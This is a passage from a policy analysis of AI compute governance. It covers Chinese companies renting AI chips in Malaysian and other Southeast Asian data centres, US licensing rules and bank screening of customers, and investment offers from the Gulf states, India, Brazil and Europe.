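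Malaysia also keeps only part of the money invested. Operators import most of their servers, cooling systems and network equipment, and AMRO notes that a finished data centre often employs only 30 to 50 full-time staff. If all 117 sites opened with 50 staff each, they would provide fewer than 6,000 permanent jobs. Malaysia earns more from electricity sales, leases and maintenance, but it would earn that income from American tenants too. Its gain from accepting Chinese customers is therefore much smaller than the headline investment, unless the buildings would otherwise stand empty.

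### How much capacity is Chinese

There is no public count of how much data-centre capacity Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Thailand Business News (2026), in *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline*, describes 32–63% of the region's capacity as linked to China. That range comes from the economist Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) and covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

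The lower figure counts capacity with known links to China through its owners or tenants. The upper figure assumes that every unknown tenant is also Chinese. The difference implies that about 31% of the capacity has unknown tenants. If those tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, the share linked to China would be about 46%. Garcia Herrero puts Malaysia and Thailand above 45% each.

However, "China-linked" covers more than data centres rented by Chinese companies. It could include a Chinese-owned building full of American customers, or one that stores videos or runs online shops and has no AI chips. The range is a reasonable guide to how much the region's data-centre business depends on China, but a poor guide to how much AI training happens there.

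Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of this overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia, which would therefore supply about 15% of the computing Chinese companies use.

Combining that with Epoch AI's estimates gives a rough amount. China's own chips, including smuggled ones, are 8% or 9% of the world total. If rented computing is additional to that and makes up 23% of the combined amount, it is about 2.5% of the world total. Southeast Asia's part is about 1.7%, equivalent to roughly 290,000 H100s. In suitable clusters, those chips could support nine or ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The calculation mixes sources and dates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even half as much would matter to a screening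 regime, although the leading American developers use far more.

### Who the tenants are

ByteDance is probably the most important tenant. Bridge Data Centres and DayOne hold 35% of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero links both to China mainly through ByteDance. Bridge belongs to Bain Capital, an American investment firm, so an American-owned operator can have Chinese customers. ByteDance also has a multibillion-dollar partnership with Oracle in Johor, according to MHI Spectra's *Powering Southeast Asia’s data center boom*.

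*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Johor through a local company, Speedmatrix, which ran them at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix also rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. At the Colossus supercomputer's power use per chip, that would run about 12,000 H100s, roughly 16 times the new American licensing threshold. Those chips would take about seven and a half months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

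In Indonesia, the Chinese company INF Tech rented the 2,300 Blackwell chips mentioned in the section on export law. Chinese companies have made similar arrangements in richer countries with well-staffed regulators. Tencent rents from a Japanese provider, ByteDance has data centres in Finland, and a California company is raising about $600 million for a South Korean site intended for the social media platform Xiaohongshu.

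Renting a chip is different from diverting one, because a rented chip stays in its data centre. The US government suspects several companies in the region of involvement in diverting chips. In November it blacklisted Speedmatrix, its Singapore-based parent Megaspeed and five related companies. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Even if true, they would not show that the region's ordinary rentals were illegal.

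### What the governments did before November 2026

Malaysia first tried to stop chips from leaving the country. In 2025, under pressure from Washington, it introduced export controls on powerful AI chips of American origin, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Companies needed a permit to send these chips abroad, but they could still install them in Johor and rent them to a Chinese company without one.

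In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States that included promises to cooperate on export controls. Those promises gave Malaysia no obvious reason to stop the rentals, which American law still allowed.

In early 2025 Singapore's prosecutors used ordinary criminal law to charge three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore and the United States are now both investigating Megaspeed. Fraud prosecutions punish people who lie about where chips are going, but they don't stop a provider from openly renting chips to a Chinese company.

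Malaysia has also become more selective about data centres in general. A 100-megawatt site uses about 4.2 million litres of water a day, and electricity demand could exceed supply in some places. In February 2026 the government began restricting new data centres that were not for AI. It used its bargaining power to get more AI data centres, without asking who would use them. A host in such demand could probably add customer checks to its permits without losing many ordinary investors.

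### Two weeks in November

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that the country was considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies applying to build one would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips. Asked about the allegations against Speedmatrix, he said there were no plans to investigate. If a company bought chips for use in its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

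The proposed law would create a register of chips, which would help officials notice if any went missing. As described, though, it would not amount to customer screening, because providers would not have to identify their customers. A Chinese developer could therefore rent registered chips without appearing on the register.

Six days later, after Washington announced its new rule, Johari said data centres in Malaysia should comply. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction", promised to inform all 117 approved projects, and said Malaysia would ask the United States to explain the licensing requirements. He expected that some companies might face closer customer checks by American authorities. By then Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, although Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and "cannot simply accuse".

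Malaysia responded just as quickly when the United States blacklisted seven companies. The next day, 24 November, it said it would advise data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. DayOne told its lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's tenancy within 90 days (Faisal, 2026, *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*).

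The earlier calculation about chip supply would predict this. More than half of Malaysia's capacity may have nothing to do with China, and that capacity needs the same suppliers. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with RM38 billion from China. Protecting Chinese tenants would have put the larger part of the business at risk.

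However, telling companies to obey takes little effort. Malaysia has not promised to search data centres for unlicensed Chinese customers, and Johari's wording suggests that the government regards these checks as America's job.

### How lenders began to screen customers

Banks have reacted more forcefully than governments. Data centres in Southeast Asia rely heavily on loans and have borrowed $48 billion since 2023. A data centre that cannot get chips may be unable to repay, so lenders now want to know who its customers are.

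Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three big banks have asked borrowers to disclose who ultimately uses their AI chips and to prove that they comply with the new rule, according to CFi.CN's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site. Singapore's financial regulator has told banks to be vigilant. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms about US chip controls to a loan for Bridge, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026).

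The table shows four loans that ran into trouble within a week of the rule taking effect. The details come from CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026).

| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders' checks delayed |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
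| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | One fund withdrew |

*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four delayed loans total about $7.8 billion. Reportedly, none had been cancelled by late November. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States.

The scrutiny also affects projects without an obvious Chinese tenant. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that Nvidia is helping to develop, arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not yet drawn on it. Its lenders are asking whether it can legally receive and use the chips in Indonesia, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A lawyer in Singapore expects some banks to demand an American licence before they release money for chips. Data-centre operators may in turn ask customers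 to name the users and report any change of ownership.

Those checks are much like the ones Egan and Heim proposed, and they are reaching Malaysia and Indonesia without a local screening law or a treaty. FATCA also worked through banks, but it imposed a fixed penalty, whereas here each bank judges its own risk and could relax its checks if licences prove easy to get. Banks also care only whether a customer endangers the loan, so they have no reason to ask an Indian or Emirati developer about dangerous models.

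Chinese loans could help companies get around US pressure. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in Southeast Asia. Those banks have less reason to fear Washington, though they would still lose money if the chips never arrived.

Lending for data centres has also continued. Borrowers across Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for them between January and early December 2026, 45% more than in 2025. They raised most of that before the rule, so the total mainly reflects how willing lenders were beforehand. OCBC, one of the Singapore banks, said most of its data-centre lending serves American hyperscalers and that it had found no major problem.

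### Whether these states were compute havens

Southeast Asia arguably profited from the absence of screening. Chinese companies wanted chips that the United States would not sell them, and providers in Malaysia gave them access to those chips without having to ask what they were for. This business provided perhaps 15% of China's computing. When the United States began to require licences for large Chinese customers, banks immediately doubted whether projects that depended on those customers could repay their loans. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa expected that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen".

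The opposing case is that these countries broke no rule that applied to them. The United States could have restricted compute rentals years earlier but chose not to, and Chinese companies can still legally rent from data centres on American soil. Johor's growth began when Singapore ran short of space and power, and American companies came for many of the same reasons as Chinese ones. Malaysia also added controls on re-exporting chips at Washington's request.

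American export controls explain why Chinese companies rented computing power abroad, but not why so many chose Malaysia. Japan, Finland and the United States had no general duty to screen AI customers either, and before November 2026 Malaysia's oversight was not clearly weaker than that of most other hosts. Cheap power, quick construction, nearby cables and good relations with Beijing better explain the choice.

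Malaysia is therefore not really a haven, but its case supports part of the worry about havens. It shows that customers who cannot buy chips will rent them abroad on a large scale, and that private companies will build data centres for them if the law allows it. If most large hosts had adopted screening in 2023 and Malaysia had not, it would have become a haven with the same data centres, tenants and policy.

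### What would settle the question

The dates of the leases would help show whether US export controls drove Chinese demand for data centres in Southeast Asia. The United States first barred sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, the year Singapore ended its pause on new data centres. If Chinese companies signed most of their leases after that, and asked mainly for chips the United States would not sell them, the controls probably drove the demand. If they had already reserved similar amounts of space, or wanted it mostly for TikTok and online shopping in the region, the controls mattered less. Total capacity can't show which is true, because demand for AI rose sharply worldwide at about the same time.

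Rental prices would show how much the access was worth. Suppose an American company pays $2.00 an hour for a chip in Johor and a Chinese company pays $2.40 for the same chip in the same building. The extra 40 cents might be a premium for computing the Chinese company could not get at home. It might also reflect a shorter contract or a greater risk of default, so a fair comparison needs contracts with similar terms. If both paid $2.00, the host would have earned no premium from Chinese customers, although they might still have helped it fill more buildings. These contracts are mostly confidential, but banks and the companies now selling data centres have copies.

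Cancelled projects would be more visible evidence. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, licence decisions, cancelled leases and whether American hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. If the hyperscalers take it at about the same price, Johor's land and power made the sites valuable. If the buildings stay empty, their value depended on customers who could not get the chips elsewhere.

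The American rule's exemption for American companies complicates that test, because even a Malaysian company serving only local banks could fail for lack of a licence. A better test would compare two non-American companies in Malaysia, one with mainly Chinese customers and one with none. Another comparison is possible in Japan, where only large Chinese customers trigger the licence requirement.

The US and Chinese governments could bargain over the rule before their truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the rule survives, existing providers have until 17 February to obtain licences for their large Chinese customers. Malaysia's response to any provider that keeps serving those customers without a licence will be better evidence of whether it is willing to act as a haven than anything its ministers said in November.

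## What the Gulf states, India, Brazil and Europe have offered investors

Johor attracted data centres with cheap land, spare power and quick permits, without having to promise investors anything about their customers. Other governments have made more formal offers, mostly about speed, tax or access to chips. The United Arab Emirates, which has the largest project outside the United States, promised Washington to tighten customer checks.

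### Chips in exchange for checks

In late 2024 the news site Transformer described what drew AI companies to the Gulf. One forecast was that AI data centres would need an extra 130 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, while total American generation was likely to grow by only 30 gigawatts. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia could build power stations fast, were less strict about permits and had oil money to invest.

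The Gulf states lacked chips, and American officials worried that, given their links with China, they might smuggle chips there, rent computing power to Chinese companies or train models for them. G42, the main AI company in Abu Dhabi, therefore said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not deal with companies on the US export blacklist. Saudi Arabia was reportedly taking similar steps.

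In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and run with American partners. Under the public terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirates promised strict measures against diversion, the two governments would "enhance Know-Your-Customer protocols" for the campus, and only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers could use its capacity. Fortune (2025) reported that the Emirati ambassador called the arrangement a new "Gold Standard" for security.

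The announcement does not explain how the checks would work, for example whether providers must trace a customer's owners or ask what it is training. It does show that a rich host state with plenty of electricity was willing to offer customer screening to get chips.

### How many chips the Gulf has received

Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the Emirates by November 2025, under licences from the Biden administration. The May 2025 agreement allowed the country to buy up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the first licences under it covered only American companies with data centres there, and none of the chips were for G42.

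On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish in its statement. If a GB300 performs at least as well as the older B200, each company's allowance equals about 80,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

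Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that the approval covered the first phase of the campus. Humain was much further from its goal, since it had said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

Deliveries are harder to track than approvals. The ambassador announced the first shipment to the Emirates in May 2026, according to *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026), published by the promotional site UAE Preferred, but the article doesn't say how many chips were included. Two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts have been built and are entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced that they would install about 27,000 chips in Saudi Arabia in stages, starting before the end of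 the year. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, adds that larger deployments should follow from mid-2027.

### The Emirates' special status

In July 2026 the United States went further and let some organisations in the Emirates receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the approved organisations, which are Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence unless they are added to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days on applications to join it.

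G42 and Core42 lose their place on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or are approved again. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that G42 is considering selling shares to American investors, though a minority stake might not be enough. If G42 did become American, US law could apply to its data centres through their owner, as it already can to Microsoft's.

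Critics feared that the Emirates would rent the new capacity to China, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that Chinese-owned companies still needed a licence to receive chips in the Emirates. But the critics had some reason for concern, because training a model for a Chinese company required a licence only if the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November rule on remote access has since extended licensing to large Chinese customers of data centres anywhere outside the United States. The rule presumably covers approved Emirati companies too, because their status does not override restrictions on particular users.

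The Emirates also gave more than customer checks in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for American military operations, including the 2026 campaign against Iran, and its promise to match its domestic AI investment with investment in the United States. A host with a military base or a large investment fund may get chips on easier terms than one that only screens its customers well. Other governments could reasonably conclude that their relations with Washington matter more than how well they screen customers.

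American approval could still become harder to get. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, members of Congress pressed for several chip-control bills. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie researcher, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to how buyers use its chips.

### What the war did to Gulf projects

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE in a video. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is next to an air base that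 American aircraft use.

After Iranian attacks, the UAE began to redesign its AI data centre project, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials had planned a single site of ten square miles but now favour several smaller ones, some of them underground, with air defences and blast-resistant concrete. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, notes that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. The first phase will probably go ahead on the original site with extra protection, according to Cailian Press's *中东战火波及AI基建* (2026), and G42 says work is on schedule.

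Even if the campus were split up, its sites could still be large enough for frontier training. If the remaining 4 gigawatts were divided among ten sites, each would have 400 megawatts, more than the largest known AI supercomputer used in March 2025.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the Emirates first for data-centre investment before allowing for the war. They then modelled two versions of the war, using assumptions they call highly uncertain.

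| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computer equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of the investment | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value of an Emirati data centre compared with an American one | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged-war scenario, the Emirates would rank sixth of the ten countries. Even that scenario may underestimate the price of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. If that is a yearly price and an owner insured its whole investment, the premium would be five times what the scenario assumes.

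In June, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) covered a forum whose message was roughly that large companies are "not going to walk away". That is plausible for companies that have already built in the Emirates, but new investors can still choose Texas or Finland. A state that is less attractive to ordinary customers has more reason to court customers who cannot go elsewhere. But the Emirates depend on American chips and on American protection from Iran, which gives them a strong reason not to.

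### A Saudi data centre under foreign law

Saudi Arabia has also proposed exempting some data centres from its own law. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment. The idea resembles a "data embassy", such as the one in Luxembourg where Estonia keeps copies of government records under Estonian control. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
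- An extended hub would be run by a company under the law of a foreign state that had made such an agreement.
- A virtual hub would keep a customer's data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities had approved. That state's courts could issue orders about the data, and Saudi officials would help to carry them out.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and the government does not appear to have adopted the law since.

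Whether these hubs would escape screening depends on whose law they used. If France joined a screening regime and Saudi Arabia did not, a hub under French law might have to screen its customers even though a neighbouring data centre under Saudi law would not. A hub that chose the law of a state with no screening could avoid the requirement, much as shipowners use flags of convenience to avoid stricter rules. Saudi Arabia would have some control over which laws hubs could choose, because it would decide which states to deal with.

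It is also unclear how much of the foreign law would apply. The draft mainly covers who can demand access to a customer's data, whereas screening requires the provider to find out who the customer is. Saudi officials might leave enforcement to the foreign state, while that state assumes Saudi Arabia is responsible because the data centre is there. A screening regime could avoid this gap by making each member responsible for every large data centre on its territory, whichever law governs the data inside. American chip licences would apply to the hubs in any case.

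### India's tax holiday

In its February 2026 budget, India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers abroad from Indian data centres. They must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller, whose profits remain taxable. The company that runs the data centre also pays Indian tax. If it belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the tax authorities will accept a declared profit of 15% of its costs. A data-centre company with costs of $100 million would therefore declare $15 million of profit and pay just under $4 million in tax, at a rate of about 25%.

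The tax holiday mainly removes the risk that India will tax a share of a foreign company's worldwide cloud profits because some of its machines are in India. In the Carnegie model, the holiday is worth nearly as much as opening a year earlier, but several of the largest projects were announced before it, including Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025 and Microsoft's $17.5 billion investment in India that December. The companies may have expected some tax relief when they committed.

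India's customer checks are stricter than most, and it did not offer to relax them. A 2022 order by CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, requires data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership and reason for using the service, and to keep these records for at least five years. The order has no special rules for AI training, and providers do not routinely report customers to the government, but it covers much of the information that Egan and Heim wanted.

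The order also applied to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India and serving Indian users from machines abroad. Their customers pay for privacy, and a VPN company can replace a rented server in days. But the order's identity checks evidently did not deter Google and Microsoft, which announced their investments three years later.

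### Brazil's interrupted tax relief

Brazil's government created Redata, a tax scheme for data centres, by provisional measure in September 2025. It suspended several federal taxes on computer equipment, including import duty on equipment that Brazilian companies did not make. In return, data centres had to use clean energy, reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and spend 2% of the value of their tax-free purchases on research in Brazil.

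Such taxes can be expensive. Scaling up the Carnegie model's figure for a 20% tariff on servers gives a cost of about $290 million if the buyer bears all of it. Brazil was therefore removing a disadvantage that many of its competitors do not have.

A provisional measure expires unless Congress turns it into law. The lower house passed a replacement bill in February 2026, but the Senate had not voted when the measure lapsed that month. The tax break had lasted five months, so an investor planning a twelve-year project could not rely on it.

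The best-known project in Brazil used a different tax break. In December 2025 TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in a data centre at Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The site will use wind power and is in an export zone with its own tax relief. Large deliveries of American chips to it could now need a licence, both because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese and because the November rule names Brazil. The exemption for systems that recommend videos might cover some of the data centre's work.

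Brazil has said little about being on that list. *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026) reports that its government is monitoring developments, whereas Singapore has begun talks with Washington about "trusted access" for its companies. The article relies on Nigel Green, an investment adviser, who expects countries that settle their position quickly to win most of the next projects. He also says that Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil "have done very well out of being open to everyone". This is an outsider's description, and none of the three governments appears to have advertised its policy in those terms.

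### A European plan to trade security for speed

Europe's most relevant offer is still a proposal. In *AI data centres in Europe*, a submission to the European Commission, the think tank Centre for Future Generations calls for a regulation that would make most EU countries create "special compute zones". Each zone would start with at least 200 megawatts of power and could grow to a gigawatt by 2030.

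*Special Compute Zones*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes zones where a developer would apply for every permit through one office and could start building if the authorities didn't decide within 180 days. Governments would assess each zone's environmental effects beforehand, so a project that met the published conditions would be approved automatically. The think tank says permits now take more than two years in most EU member states, and elsewhere gives an average of over four years. At the Carnegie model's rate, saving 18 months would be worth roughly $800 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site, but only if the grid connection was ready just as soon.

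The zones would also have three levels of security. Most commercial work would need ordinary protections, such as encryption of the model. Training a large model would require tests by authorised hackers and automatic detection of unusual activity. For defence, elections and other critical uses, intelligence agencies would vet staff. The Commission would update the list of critical uses with help from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

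These measures protect a customer's model from thieves and spies but do not establish whether the customer is trustworthy, so a barred developer could in principle be well protected. However, an operator needs to know what the customer is doing to choose the right level of security, and the regulation could require it to establish the customer's identity at the same time. Under the proposal, chips would also report their approximate location to reassure the United States that nobody has smuggled them to China. That would help against diversion but would not reveal who was renting the chips.

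The plan's most useful idea for a screening regime is that companies would accept stricter rules in exchange for something worth far more than the cost of complying. A government that joined a regime could copy this by reserving its fastest permits for data centres that screen their customers.

### The offers compared

| Government | Main attraction | Position on customers | Status in early December 2026 |
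|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Fast construction, power and state capital | Promised tighter customer checks; capacity for US hyperscalers and approved providers | First 200 MW entering commissioning; chip access for G42 due to lapse in April 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Power and state capital | Accepted US security and reporting conditions | Up to 35,000 chips approved; about 27,000 planned in stages |
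| Saudi Arabia (draft hub law) | Foreign law for some data centres | Depends on the foreign state | Apparently not adopted |
| India | Tax holiday to 2047 | Providers must already record who customers are and their purpose | Announced in February 2026 |
| Brazil (Redata) | Relief from taxes on equipment | At least 10% of capacity for the local market | Lapsed in February 2026; replacement bill passed the lower house |
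| Europe (special compute zones) | Permits within 180 days | Security level depends on the use; no identity checks specified | Think-tank proposal |

### Whether anyone advertises freedom from screening

None of these governments appears to have openly offered investors freedom from customer screening, and the Emirates publicly promised the opposite. The Saudi draft comes closest, but it offers a choice of law, which could lead to stricter checks as easily as weaker ones.

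This silence is weak evidence that governments would refuse to become havens. Few countries make compute providers screen their customers, so advertising an exemption would do little to attract investors. A government that depends on American chips also has good reason not to advertise one. It could offer the exemption privately, or never pass a screening law and let customers notice.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a particular government would be willing to run a compute haven. If a willing government had only a 5% chance of advertising this today, and an unwilling one never would, hearing nothing would lower the estimate from 30% to about 29%. Once most large hosts screened their customers, an exemption from screening would be valuable, and a willing government might have a 50% chance of advertising it. Hearing nothing would then lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%.

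For now, how a government treats its existing rules is more informative. India would be giving up a check it already has if it stopped enforcing its record-keeping order for foreign cloud companies, as would the Emirates if they let G42 serve large Chinese customers without the required licence. A law that made it a crime to reveal who rents a data centre's chips would be an even clearer sign. Switzerland passed a similar law for its banks in 1934 and did not need to advertise to attract clients.
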